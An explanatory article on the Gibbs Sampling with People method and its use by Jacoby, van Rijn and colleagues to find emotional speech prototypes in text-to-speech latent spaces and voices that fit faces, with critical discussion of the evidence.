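# Nori Jacoby and colleagues on finding emotions and voices in text-to-speech models with human sampling

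## How Gibbs Sampling with People works (2008 to 2020)

Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP) is a method from cognitive science for finding out what people have in mind when they apply a word such as "sad" or "trustworthy" to something they hear or see. A participant in an online experiment moves a slider that changes one property of a sound or picture, and stops where the result best fits the word. The next participant usually starts from that result, with a slider for a different property. From 2020, Nori Jacoby and colleagues applied the method to synthetic speech, first to find out how listeners think an angry, happy or sad speaker sounds, and later which voice they expect to go with a face.

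The method addresses the problem that listeners can recognize sad speech but can't list the pitch, tempo and loudness that make it sad. Asking them directly therefore yields little, and testing every combination would take too long. A voice with ten adjustable properties, each with ten settings, allows ten billion versions of one sentence, and a listener would need more than 600 years to hear them all at two seconds each. Comparing recordings in pairs is also impractical, since 1,000 recordings make 499,500 pairs. Most earlier research on emotional speech relied on actors, whose performances may be stereotyped.

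*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. Peter Harrison and Raja Marjieh contributed equally to the paper, and Jacoby was its last author. Pol van Rijn designed and ran its emotional speech experiments, then conceived, ran and wrote up the speech studies of 2021 and 2022, with Jacoby as senior author. Jacoby and Elisabeth André supervised van Rijn's resulting doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Emotional Prosody using Human-in-the-Loop Algorithms* (2025). Jacoby trained in mathematics and computational neuroscience, and worked at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt when the 2020 paper came out. He is now Assistant Professor of Psychology at Cornell University, according to the University of Cambridge's page *Nori Jacoby*, and heads the Computational Cognition Lab there.

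Prosody is how someone says something (pitch, loudness, timing, voice quality), as opposed to which words they say. A text-to-speech (TTS) model turns written text into spoken audio. Like other generative models, it has internal numerical settings, and each combination of settings produces a different output. The set of all combinations is the model's latent space. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one thing inside a model, such as a speaking style or a speaker's voice.

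### A choice between two stimuli

GSP grew out of an older method, Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP). In 2008 Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, had human participants carry out one step of a standard computer algorithm. (Jacoby later spent part of 2016 as a visiting fellow in Griffiths's laboratory, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' page *Dr. Nori Jacoby*.)

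Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms draw samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to compute outright. A run starts at some point x. At each step the algorithm proposes a nearby point x\* and either moves there or stays put. Under one common rule, the Barker rule, the chance of moving is

A = π(x\*) / (π(x\*) + π(x)),

where π is the distribution of interest. A proposal three times as probable as the current point wins three times out of four. To see why this works, multiply A by π(x), the chance of being at x in the first place. The product is π(x)π(x\*) / (π(x) + π(x\*)), and swapping x and x\* leaves it unchanged. Moves from x to x\* are therefore as frequent as moves back, and a long run visits each point in proportion to its probability.

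Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that psychologists had long used the same formula as a model of human choice. Suppose you see two stick figures and learn that one is a giraffe. If you have no prior reason to favour either, and both are about equally likely to appear as something other than a giraffe, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is the giraffe as p(x₁|giraffe) / (p(x₁|giraffe) + p(x₂|giraffe)). People often choose in proportion to such probabilities rather than always picking the more likely option. When they do, their choices can serve as the algorithm's acceptance step, and the figures they pick are samples from their own idea of a giraffe. Van Rijn compares the process to police work, where an artist redraws a suspect's face until it matches the witness's memory.

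Sanborn and Griffiths tested the idea by teaching people a category whose distribution was known. Participants learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, which could be any height. They then chose repeatedly between two fish, and the experimenters compared the distribution of the chosen heights with the one they had taught. The averages matched well, but the spreads were too wide, perhaps because people perceive heights imprecisely. The analysis covered 40 of the 50 people recruited and left out eight whose runs never crossed one another, a sign that the runs had not settled. The result is therefore evidence of the method's accuracy when it converges, but weaker evidence of how often it converges.

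MCMCP is slow. A choice between two stimuli carries at most one bit of information, whereas a slider with 25 positions can carry up to 4.6 bits. The experimenter also has to decide how far the proposals should jump. With small jumps, a run takes very long to cross the space, and with large ones it rarely lands close enough to a good stimulus to refine it. Sanborn and Griffiths ended their paper by suggesting Gibbs sampling as an alternative, if someone could find a clever way to get people to do it.

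### From a slider to a sampler

Gibbs sampling handles a space of many dimensions by changing one dimension at a time. The current stimulus is a list of numbers, z₁ to zₙ. The algorithm draws a new value for z₁ from its distribution given all the other numbers, then a new value for z₂ given the rest, and so on, returning to z₁ after zₙ. In GSP, a participant supplies each draw by moving a slider. Each adjustment is an iteration, and a series of iterations towards one target word is a chain.

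But people with a slider try to find the best position, and picking the best is not the same as drawing at random. Harrison and colleagues bridge the gap with a model of choice from economics. Each slider position i has a utility for the participant, meaning how well the stimulus fits the target:

Uᵢ = lᵢ + nᵢ

Here lᵢ is the stable part of Uᵢ and nᵢ is noise. The noise includes errors of perception and attention, and differences of opinion when several people contribute to a chain. The participant picks the position with the highest Uᵢ, so they pick position i if, for every other position j, the noise nⱼ is smaller than lᵢ − lⱼ + nᵢ.

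The next step needs an assumption about the noise: that it is independent from one position to the next and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, whose width is 1/γ. For a given value of nᵢ, independence allows us to multiply the chances of beating each rival. Averaging the product over all values of nᵢ then gives a simple formula:

p(i) = exp(γ·lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ·lⱼ)

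So a person who always picks the position that seems best still produces random draws, with better positions coming up more often. This removes a weakness of the original MCMCP theory, which had to assume, without explanation, that people match probabilities. With only two options, the same model reduces to the Barker rule.

What remains is to show that these draws add up to something meaningful across all the sliders. Consider the distribution over whole stimuli

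p(z) ∝ exp(γ·l(z)).

If we hold every dimension but one fixed, the probabilities along the remaining slider are exp(γ·l) divided by the sum of exp(γ·l) over that slider, which is the choice formula. Each adjustment is therefore a draw from the conditional distribution that Gibbs sampling requires. If the stimuli in many chains already follow p(z), they still follow it after participants adjust one coordinate. Because noise gives every position some chance, a chain can reach any part of the space from any start, and over many rounds it visits stimuli in proportion to exp(γ·l(z)). When the utility is the logarithm of a probability, such as how likely an image is given the word "dog", the chain samples from that probability raised to the power γ. Pleasantness has no such underlying probability, so the samples cluster where utility is high. The algebra does not require a human participant, and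 *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 instead.

The assumptions are only roughly true. Neighbouring slider positions look or sound alike, so their noise is probably correlated, and participants seldom try every position. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect skipped positions to do little harm, because people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between two points. Bell-curve noise doesn't give a simple formula, but it should behave much the same. I think the theory gives good reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence that it does comes from separate groups of people who rate the results.

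### What noise and averaging do

The number γ matters a great deal in practice. Take a slider with three positions whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2.

| Position | Utility | Chance of choice, γ = 1 | Chance of choice, γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | .09 | .00 |
| 2 | 1 | .24 | .05 |
| 3 | 2 | .67 | .95 |

With γ at 1, a third of the answers miss the best position, and a long series of answers shows how the three positions compare. With γ at 3, nearly everyone chooses position 3, and we learn little about the other two. As γ grows further, GSP turns from sampling into optimisation, with each slider moving straight to its best point. This yields good examples of the target, but a chain without noise can get stuck at a stimulus that no single slider can improve, even though a better one exists.

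Experimenters can't set γ directly, since it is a property of the participants, but they can imitate a higher value through aggregation. They give the same slider to several people and pass on the mean or median of their answers, or the peak of a smoothed histogram. In the example with γ = 1, single answers average 2.58 with a standard deviation of 0.65. The mean of ten answers has the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.21, so it will usually lie between 2.2 and 3 and almost never near the bottom position. Aggregation also lets several people use one set of stimuli, which helps when a model takes long to generate them.

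However, aggregated chains show the peak of people's idea better than its spread. If ten-person averages for "lavender" all come out as nearly the same purple, people may still disagree about lavender, because averaging alone narrows the results. Even without aggregation, the spread is hard to interpret because it depends on the unknown γ. Averages can also mislead when a slider has two good positions. In another experiment in the 2020 paper, 134 participants adjusted the two upper notes of a three-note chord to make it pleasant, without aggregation. Their chains moved between many separate peaks, including intervals of four and seven semitones above the bass. Averaging one person's choice of four with another's choice of seven would have produced 5.5, which neither wanted.

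In a within-participant chain, one person makes all the adjustments, so the samples reflect that person's idea of the target. In an across-participant chain, a different person makes each adjustment, so the chain drifts towards the idea the group shares, and differences between people count as noise. People in within-participant chains may remember earlier stimuli and respond to those, but when van Rijn ran the 2020 emotional speech experiment both ways, the results were similar.

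### The colour test

Harrison and colleagues first compared GSP with MCMCP on colours, where failures are easy to see. The targets were eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. Three numbers set each colour's hue, saturation and lightness. Each of the 422 participants used one of three procedures: MCMCP, plain GSP, or GSP that passed on the mean of ten answers. Each procedure had five across-participant chains per word, which started from random colours and ran for 30 iterations. In a validation experiment, a separate group of 322 people then rated how well the generated colours fit their target words, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much).

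GSP reached higher ratings than MCMCP, and did so sooner. Aggregation raised the ratings further, but the aggregated chains took 312 participants, compared with 53 for plain GSP and 57 for MCMCP.

The follow-up experiments tested fairly thoroughly whether the comparison was unfair to the older method, MCMCP. Slider trials take longer than two-way choices, but plain GSP still did better for the same amount of participants' time. Trying five jump sizes for MCMCP made little difference, nor did rewording the question. Averaging over ten people helped MCMCP only slightly, since ten votes between two colours still produce only one binary choice. Ratings also favour a method that finds the most typical colour, while MCMCP might be better at covering the whole range, so the team had people rate 4,000 randomly chosen colours and compared the results with the distributions from each method. MCMCP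 had peaks at colours that raters thought bore no resemblance to the word, such as red for "grass" and blue for "lemon", which counts against it as a sampler too, at least within 30 iterations. However, colour has only three dimensions and a well-understood set of sliders, and the team acknowledges that MCMCP may suit some other domains better.

### Faces, and what the image model adds

Colour comes with ready-made sliders, but faces and voices don't. For faces, Harrison and colleagues derived sliders from StyleGAN, a neural network trained on Flickr photographs to generate realistic portraits. Its latent space has too many dimensions for people to adjust one by one, so the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept the top ten components. Each became a slider that ran two standard deviations either way from the average face. Because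 the network was slow, a server made a short video in advance of the face changing along one component, and the participant's slider moved through the frames.

The six targets were "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" and "youthful". Each target had three chains of 50 iterations, and each iteration passed on the mean of five answers. The chains used 293 US participants, and 179 others rated the faces. Ratings rose steeply during the first ten iterations, a single pass through the sliders, and mostly stayed level after that. The exception was "trustworthy", as the chains had limited success in producing faces that raters found trustworthy. The faces kept changing after the ratings levelled off, so even with five answers per step the process was still partly sampling rather than settling on one best face.

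Two other statistical techniques for finding slider directions did about as well in the end, but components 71 to 80 did badly because moving them hardly changes the face. Van Rijn later listed what a good set of sliders needs, including smooth and predictable changes, little overlap between sliders, and coverage of everything relevant to the target. Ten components can't guarantee that coverage. If the face people have in mind lies outside the range of the sliders, GSP will return the nearest one inside it, and nothing in the chain will show this.

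Biases in the network also affect the results. The researchers collected judgments of age, gender, ethnicity, smiling, glasses and clothing for the training photographs, random StyleGAN faces and the GSP results. Men looked somewhat older than women in the photographs, and the network widened the gap. If participants associate youth with attractiveness but have no preference between men and women, their "attractive" chains will still tend to end with women, because moving a slider towards a younger face tends to make the face more female as well. Similarly, an association between age and intelligence would lead to men, who also wore glasses and formal clothes more often in the photographs. Much of what looks like a stereotype held by the participants may therefore come from the network, and researchers can't separate the two using the chains alone. The training photographs may also have contributed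 to the prevalence of white faces in the results.

The faces probably depend partly on the participants. When the team repeated the study with people from several countries, about half of them from India, the three final "intelligent" faces included a woman and a non-white man, whereas all three from a comparable US group were white men. This is only weak evidence, because there were just three chains per word.

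Harrison and colleagues give three warnings about the method. First, researchers should not mistake what people believe for what is true. If glasses appear in chains for "intelligent", this is evidence that participants associate glasses with intelligence, not that people who wear glasses are more intelligent. They therefore advise against using GSP results to train machine-learning systems, unless the purpose is explicitly to study stereotypes. Second, researchers should analyse and report biases in both the stimuli and the participant group, and avoid them where possible. Harrison and colleagues recruited all their own participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers don't represent the world's population. Third, researchers who combine GSP with a deep generative model should treat the findings as exploratory and ideally confirm them in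 controlled experiments that do not use the model.

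## Finding angry, happy and sad speech in a latent space (2020 to 2021)

For their first experiment on emotional speech, Harrison and colleagues built the sliders by hand. They took one female speaker's recordings of three emotionally neutral sentences and gave participants seven audio effects to change how she said them. Each participant read a short scenario that made the target emotion clear, then tried to make the speech sound angry, happy or sad. The scenario for sadness, for example, described an irrevocable loss.

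### Seven hand-built sliders

Four of the effects changed the length of the sentence and the level, range and slope of its pitch. A fifth added jitter, small irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds that make a voice sound rough. The last two controlled the depth and speed of tremolo, a regular wavering in loudness. Each slider had 25 positions. Chains started from the unaltered recording because random settings often made the speech sound unrealistic. The 110 US participants completed two chains each, 220 in all. Every chain ran for 21 iterations, or three sweeps through the sliders.

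The table gives the range of each slider and the typical result for each emotion. A dash means the team did not single out that feature.

| Slider | Range | Sad | Happy | Angry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 80% to 120% of the original | long | short | short |
| Pitch level | 37 Hz down to 37 Hz up | – | high | low |
| Pitch range | 20% to 180% of the original | narrow | wide | wide |
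| Pitch slope | 37 Hz steeper to 37 Hz flatter | shallow | shallow | falling |
| Jitter | none to strong | high | – | – |
| Tremolo depth | 0.01 to 10 dB | unused | unused | unused |
| Tremolo speed | 0 to 5 Hz | unused | unused | unused |

These profiles broadly agree with earlier research on emotional speech. In the chains, slower sad speech also tended to be rougher (a correlation of .28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but angry and happy speech showed no such link. In all three emotions, a higher voice went with a flatter pitch slope.

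A separate group of 161 people then rated how angry, happy and sad the results sounded, on the same four-point scale as in the colour test. The researchers calculated a contrast by subtracting the average rating for the other two emotions from the rating for the intended one. The contrast rose during the first sweep and then levelled off at about 0.9 points, out of a possible 3. Listeners therefore recognized the emotions, but the experiment included no acted recordings, so we can't tell how these voices compare with an actor's.

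Van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring emotional prototypes in a high dimensional TTS latent space*, set out to remove three weaknesses of the hand-built sliders. The researchers had to decide in advance which features matter, and they guessed wrong about tremolo. Van Rijn noted in the thesis that participants did not use it. Changing only one feature, such as pitch, can also distort a recording, because the features of a real voice change together. Finally, a slope and a range can't describe all the ways pitch rises and falls over a sentence.

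### A speech model with ten styles

The 2021 experiment replaced the audio effects with GST Tacotron, a TTS model that Wang, Stanton and colleagues developed at Google (*Style Tokens*, 2018). Its base model, Tacotron, learns from recordings and their transcripts to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. A second program turns the spectrogram into audio. Because a transcript doesn't specify how the words are spoken, such models often learn an average delivery, which sounds flat. Style tokens give the model the information about delivery that the transcript lacks.

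During training, a part of the model called the reference encoder compresses each recording into a fixed-length list of numbers. An attention module compares this list with ten style tokens, which are also lists of numbers and start out random. It gives each token a weight according to how similar the two are, and the model adds up the weighted tokens:

s = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₀t₁₀

Here t₁ to t₁₀ are the tokens, w₁ to w₁₀ are their weights, and s is the style embedding. Tacotron receives s and the text, and learns to reproduce the recording. Training adjusts the whole model, including the tokens, to reduce errors in the reproduction, so nobody has to label any recording as fast, lively or sad. Because the text already supplies the words, the tokens mostly come to represent how the speaker says them.

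Wang and colleagues found that one token produced faster speech and another more animated speech. Other tokens combined features, such as a low pitch with a slow pace, because those features occurred together in the training recordings. This largely solves the problem of distortion, since each slider changes several features in a combination the model learned from a real speaker. However, participants can only search among that speaker's habits. Van Rijn and colleagues trained their copy of the model on audiobooks read by Catherine Byers, a professional whose storytelling style Wang and colleagues describe as "animated and emotive".

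After training, the reference encoder is no longer needed, because a user can set the weights directly. In the 2021 experiment, participants set them with sliders. The model had four parallel attention modules with ten weights each, which would have required 40 sliders. Corresponding weights in the four modules correlated at .65 on average, so the team gave all four modules the same values and needed only ten sliders.

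A space learned without emotion labels might not contain emotions at all. Schiller, Mertes and colleagues, including van Rijn, tested a related question in *Analysis by Synthesis* (2021). They trained the same kind of model further on Dutch recordings of conflicts on trains and at service desks, then used its style embeddings to classify how far each conflict had escalated. Accuracy, averaged over the three escalation levels, was 61.1%, compared with 59.8% for the best existing method and 33.3% for guessing. However, this version of the model had also been trained on the test recordings, though without their escalation labels. The best version not trained on them reached 58.6%. The style embeddings clearly carry some emotional information, but the evidence that they carry more than other acoustic measures is weak.

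### From neutral speech to a sad voice

Suppose a chain has the target "sad" and the sentence "The pencils have all been used", one of three sentences in the experiment. All ten weights start at zero, because extreme values can distort the speech. A participant gets a slider for one token and hears the sentence change as the slider moves. The slider has 32 positions from −0.24 to 0.38, in steps of 0.02. This range covers 94% of the weights the model assigned to its training recordings. A negative weight roughly reverses a style. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the token for fast speech by a negative number, the voice slowed down.

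Five participants adjust the same slider, and the median of their answers becomes the new weight for that token. If they choose −0.10, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.30, the chain continues with 0.04. The mean, 0.064, lies between two slider positions, so none of the five would have heard that version. Another five people then adjust the next token. Ten iterations cover every token once, and the chain ends after 20 iterations, or two sweeps, with a total of 100 individual answers.

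The experiment had 130 US participants and 45 such chains, divided evenly among the three emotions and three sentences. Van Rijn and colleagues stopped it after 48 hours and analysed only the 39 chains that were complete. A separate group of 82 people rated samples from the chains, and 18 samples with random weights, for all three emotions.

The ratings for the intended emotion rose steadily over the iterations, while those for the other emotions levelled off or fell. The contrast was close to zero for both the random samples and the starting point, so the participants' choices, rather than the model alone, produced the recognizable emotions. The contrast also corrected for the model's default voice, which already sounded more happy than sad and would otherwise have given the happy chains an advantage.

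Each completed chain yields an emotional prototype, the way of speaking that a group of listeners settles on as the best fit for an emotion word. To test whether the prototypes depended on particular sentences, the researchers applied the final weights of all 39 chains to four new sentences, which made 156 new stimuli. One of the sentences was "She was waiting at my front lawn", according to the online supplement by van Rijn and colleagues. Listeners rated the new stimuli about as highly as those from the last iterations of the chains, so one search can provide settings for any number of sentences. This is partly because Wang and colleagues had designed the model's tokens to have similar effects whatever the text.

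The team also used principal component analysis to see where the prototypes lay in the latent space, plotting the style embeddings of samples from iterations 9 to 20 along the two main directions. Angry, happy and sad speech separated moderately well, and the groups began to form during the first sweep. Van Rijn and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains converged early. But every chain started from the same point, so chains with the same target might have stayed close together even if they had not yet converged. Starting them from different points would have tested convergence better.

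### Two kinds of sad speech

Van Rijn and colleagues compared the speech made with the hand-built sliders to the speech made with the speech model. They measured six features that resembled the earlier sliders: duration, three aspects of pitch, jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in loudness). Averaging each feature for each of the three emotions gave 18 values per experiment. The correlation between the two sets of values was only .27 and not statistically significant. If GSP simply revealed how listeners think a sad speaker sounds, the two experiments should have led to similar results.

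This result is weak evidence by itself. With 18 values, a correlation of .27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.2 to .65, so the profiles could be unrelated or fairly similar. The team then repeated the comparison with a much larger set of features used to detect emotion in speech. The correlation over 258 values was .31, and this time it was significant. The profiles do have something in common, but one set accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

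A further test used a classifier, a program that learned to use the acoustic features to tell the three emotions apart. The table shows its average accuracy across the emotions. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Speech used for training | Tested on 2020 speech | Tested on 2021 speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, hand-built sliders | 75.0% | 48.6% |
| 2021, speech model | 49.1% | 79.4% |

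The emotions are acoustically distinct within each experiment. A classifier trained on one experiment still does better than chance on the other, but loses most of its advantage. The scores within each experiment may be somewhat too high, because neighbouring samples from a chain differ in only one slider setting, which makes the test too easy if one is in the training data and the other in the test data.

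There are probably several ways to sound sad, with the available sliders determining which one the participants find. Each set of sliders can produce only some voices, and participants look for the saddest among them. The voices found with two different sets can both sound sad without sounding alike. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that participants in 2020 may have relied on cues that they would normally treat as secondary, because the sliders offered little else.

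Besides using different sliders, the two experiments used speakers with different voices and accents, who said different sentences. The researchers acknowledge that either difference could have changed the prototypes. A classifier trained on one speaker may also do badly on another because their voices differ, even if both express sadness in the same way. The 2020 stimuli were altered recordings, while the 2021 stimuli came from a synthesis method that gave up some sound quality for speed, which could affect fine measurements such as jitter. The comparison shows that the two searches produced different prototypes, but not how much of the difference is due to the sliders. Testing both kinds of slider with the same speaker and sentences could settle the question.

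Van Rijn's thesis is hard to reconcile with these numbers. In the general discussion, van Rijn writes that the results of GSP "strongly depend" on how researchers set up the sliders, but also that the prototypes from the two experiments are consistent, and concludes that GSP is "fairly invariant to the generative model used". That holds for recognition, since listeners recognized the intended emotions both times, but on the evidence of the 2021 paper it doesn't hold for the sounds themselves. Researchers who use GSP to describe the acoustics of sadness should therefore search more than one space.

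### Prototypes and stereotypes

The main objection to emotional prototypes is that they may be stereotypes. Van Rijn and colleagues say a clear limitation is that the voices may not represent how people express emotions in daily life. The task encourages exaggeration because participants look for the version that sounds as sad as possible, and most sad people don't sound like that.

GSP was meant to reduce this problem by not using actors, but actors' performances may be less stereotyped than this argument assumes. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* compared authentic emotional speech with performances by actors and non-actors. The acted speech had a more variable melody, but the results did not support the view that acting necessarily produces caricatures. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying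 emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to a wide range of scenarios and found no strong evidence of one typical facial expression per emotion. Authentic and acted speech also overlap in daily life, since people often adjust how they express what they feel, as *The Mirror to Our Soul?* points out.

The 2021 experiment also reintroduced performed speech, because its model was trained on recordings of a professional storyteller, and some of the books contained very expressive character voices. Van Rijn argues that a learned space should produce less extreme speech than hand-built effects because it draws on natural variation in the recordings. But participants could only choose from what the model had learned from these performances, so the "sad" voice they found may reflect audiobook narration as much as their own idea of sadness.

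The median of five answers could also hide real disagreement between people, if they differ about emotional voices as they do about faces. In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, participants developed the facial expressions that best matched their own idea of each emotion. The averages agreed with earlier research, but individuals differed substantially, and noise in the method explained only a small part of these differences. The 2020 experiment was better suited to detecting individual differences, because each chain came from one person.

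As with the faces, a shared stereotype can show what listeners expect, but not how sad people really speak. Van Rijn and colleagues propose replacing emotion words with descriptions of real-life situations. The 2020 participants read such descriptions alongside the emotion word, so using the descriptions alone would need a new experiment. Van Rijn later suggested having some participants adjust the speech to sound natural while others make it more emotional.

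The experiments were also narrow in scope. Van Rijn chose anger, happiness and sadness because they differ clearly in how pleasant and how energetic they are, which makes them easier to tell apart than sadness and boredom, for example. Each experiment used a single female voice speaking English, and all the participants were US residents. The results don't show whether the prototypes would suit a male voice or work in a tonal language such as Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words.

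GST Tacotron was popular at the time but is now outdated. Its control over speech was coarse even then, because a single style embedding covers the whole sentence. *PromptTTSD* (2026) divides expressive TTS into systems controlled by emotion tags, a reference recording, or instructions in ordinary language, and credits models based on large language models with substantial progress in the last of these. A user can now ask for a sad voice, but the result reflects what the system learned from its training data, so researchers still have to ask listeners what they themselves have in mind.

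## VoiceMe: finding a voice that fits a face (2022)

In the next study, *VoiceMe*, van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2022) had participants search for a speaker rather than an emotion. Participants saw a talking face and were asked to adjust a synthetic voice with sliders until it fitted. The sliders changed who seemed to be speaking, while the prosody stayed roughly the same. TTS models could already generate new voices from random points in a space of speaker embeddings, but this gives no control over which voice comes out. The team knew of no earlier work that had used such a model to find a voice for a particular person or character.

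### A speech model for any voice

The team built on VITS, a TTS model that Kim, Kong and Son (2021) describe in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*. Unlike Tacotron, VITS produces the audio itself, without a second program. During training, an encoder compresses a real recording into latent variables, z, and a decoder turns z back into audio. Another part of the model predicts z from the text alone. The core of the training loss is

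L = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|recording) ‖ p(z|text)).

The first term is small when the decoder reproduces the recording well. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the values of z computed from the recording differ from those the model predicts from the text. Once the two are close, the model can predict z from a new sentence and decode it into audio without a recording. Other terms train the timing of the speech and favor audio that a second network classifies as real. In tests with one speaker's voice, listeners rated the result about as highly as real speech. VITS is also faster than Tacotron, which matters when people are waiting for a slider to respond.

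The speaker embeddings came from SpeakerNet, a separate network that Koluguri, Li and colleagues (2020) built to decide whether two recordings come from the same person (speaker verification). SpeakerNet extracts features from a recording, takes their mean and standard deviation over time, and reduces the result to 256 numbers. It learned this by telling 7,205 speakers apart. Such a network can learn from noisy recordings without transcripts and produce an embedding for a voice outside its training data. Van Rijn and colleagues found that the embeddings mainly captured pitch and timbre (the colour of a voice) rather than prosody.

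A bank of 16 style tokens supplied the prosody. Style tokens can also pick up the speaker's identity, and then neither embedding would control one thing alone. The team therefore trained a small extra network to guess the speaker embedding x from the style embedding. If x̂ is the guess, the extra network tries to minimise

1 − cos(x, x̂),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The part of the model that produces the style embedding pays a penalty of

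max(0, cos(x, x̂)).

A guess with a cosine of 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.8, and a guess with a cosine of 0 adds none. The penalty never falls below zero, so the model isn't rewarded for causing guesses that point in exactly the opposite direction, which would still reveal the speaker. In the experiment, every voice had the same style embedding, with all values set to zero.

This penalty keeps speaker information out of the style embedding, but nothing stops the speaker embedding from containing other information. In *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, Stan (2023) tested SpeakerNet and five similar networks on recordings of 46 Romanian speakers. From SpeakerNet's embeddings, simple programs could estimate how long a recording was (a correlation of .80 with the true length) and how noisy it was (.76). They could also tell studio recordings from home recordings, but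 each speaker recorded in only one of these settings, so a program could succeed just by recognising the speaker. One speaker's recordings also grouped by session, which is better evidence that the embeddings reflect recording conditions, because the sessions differed in background noise and distance from the microphone. Moving a slider in VoiceMe may therefore change how noisy or distant a voice sounds as well as whose voice it is.

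### Ten sliders and 24 faces

As Harrison and colleagues had done for faces, the team used the top ten principal components as sliders. They computed these from one recording by each of 45,825 English speakers in Common Voice, a public speech collection. The sliders then produce the voice

v = m + a₁p₁ + … + a₁₀p₁₀,

where m is the average embedding, p₁ to p₁₀ are the components, and a₁ to a₁₀ are the slider settings. The ten components cover 25.4% of the variance. Ten average directions out of 256 would cover only 3.9%, so the choice was an efficient one, but almost three quarters of the variation between speakers' embeddings is still out of reach.

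The faces belonged to 24 actors in RAVDESS, a collection of audiovisual recordings. The team wanted people whom participants wouldn't recognise but whose real voices were available for comparison. They took a still of each actor from a neutral reading of "Kids are talking by the door", the sentence listed on the code page for *VoiceMe*. Image software turned each still into a cartoon and three painted portraits, in styles that stayed close to the photograph. Each actor had five pictures, including the original still, and each picture had one chain, for a total of 120 chains.

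Suppose the picture is a photograph of a woman. The chain starts with a random voice, which may well sound male. A participant watches her speak a neutral sentence, with her lips moved in time with the audio by the program Wav2Lip, and adjusts one component of the voice using a slider with 31 positions. Each iteration passes the mean of three people's answers to the next, and the chain ends after 22 iterations, slightly more than two sweeps through the components. In 48 hours, 180 US participants completed 99 of the 120 chains.

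### Gender and everything else

A separate group of 110 people rated how well each of the 2,409 voices from the chains matched its moving face, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each voice received about nine ratings. For photographs, the average rating rose from 2.7 at the random starting point to 4.0, a "good match", in the later iterations. It rose less for cartoons and least for painted portraits. Van Rijn suggests that people have less specific expectations about the voice of a cartoon or a painting. Moving lips may also look less convincing on a painting, which could lower the ratings whatever the voice.

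Nobody rated the actors' real voices with the same faces, so we can't tell whether 4.0 falls short of a natural match or is about as high as any voice would score. In the thesis, van Rijn calls the improvement over a random voice "rather modest".

Much of that improvement probably comes from gender. The average pitch started about the same for all faces, then rose for women and fell for men during the first ten iterations. It ended in the usual ranges, 165 to 255 Hz for women and 85 to 155 Hz for men. A random voice often has the wrong gender for the face, and correcting this alone should raise the ratings considerably. Van Rijn concludes that the match depended mainly on the apparent sex of the face and the voice.

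The final voices for different versions of the same face were significantly closer to each other than to the voices for another person of the same sex, although this effect was weaker than that of gender. Each version had its own chain and random starting voice, so something in the face besides gender, perhaps apparent age, seems to have guided the choices. However, the chains were not fully independent. Participants gave roughly 35 answers each on average and there were only 24 actors, so many people must have seen the same actor more than once and may have aimed for a voice they remembered.

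### Did the voices approach the real ones?

Van Rijn and colleagues also write that people were "consistently moving towards the real voice prototype" for each face. They measured the distance between the embedding at each iteration and that of the actor's own voice. It fell for about ten iterations, then rose and fell slightly.

Matching the voice's gender to the face would be enough to produce the initial fall. A single average female voice, used for every woman's face, would still be closer to most of the actresses' real voices than a random voice would. A stricter test would check whether the voice for a face is closer to that actor's own voice than to the voices of other actors of the same sex. The team had all 24 real voices but reports no such test.

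The fall could even occur without any help from the participants, because of the averaging. Suppose that a slider runs from −3 to 3, that the real voice lies at 1, and that the chain starts anywhere on the slider with equal probability. The expected squared distance to the real voice is

(average position − 1)² + variance of the position.

The random start has an average position of 0 and a variance of 3, so the expected squared distance is 1 + 3 = 4. Suppose three participants ignore the face and answer at random. The mean of their answers also has an average of 0, but its variance is only 1, so the expected squared distance drops to 1 + 1 = 2. After one sweep, a mean of three answers has replaced the random start on all ten sliders, and the distance stops falling. The steps between iterations also become smaller after the first sweep, which the team takes as a sign of convergence. The pitch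 results and the ratings show that participants did not answer at random, but the distance curve is not good evidence that they came closer to a particular person's voice.

People can agree on which voice suits a face and still be wrong about its owner. Studies of whether strangers can match real voices to real faces have had mixed results:

- Smith, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images*, found in their first two experiments that people could match voices to speaking faces better than chance, but not to still images.
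- Huestegge (2019), in *Matching Unfamiliar Voices to Static and Dynamic Faces*, found error rates of about 24% for both kinds of face, where guessing would give 50%, even though the two faces on offer always had the same gender. However, the same 14 speakers appeared again and again, so participants could work out some of the pairs by elimination, and Huestegge excluded people who performed at chance.
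- *The Benefit of Bimodal Training in Voice Learning* cites evidence that photographs can be enough, perhaps because height, weight and age affect both face and voice.
- Lavan, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining face-voice matching decisions*, had 108 people judge whether a face and a voice belonged to the same person. They were right 52% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of image. After the researchers allowed for differences between participants and between stimuli, this was no longer distinguishable from chance.

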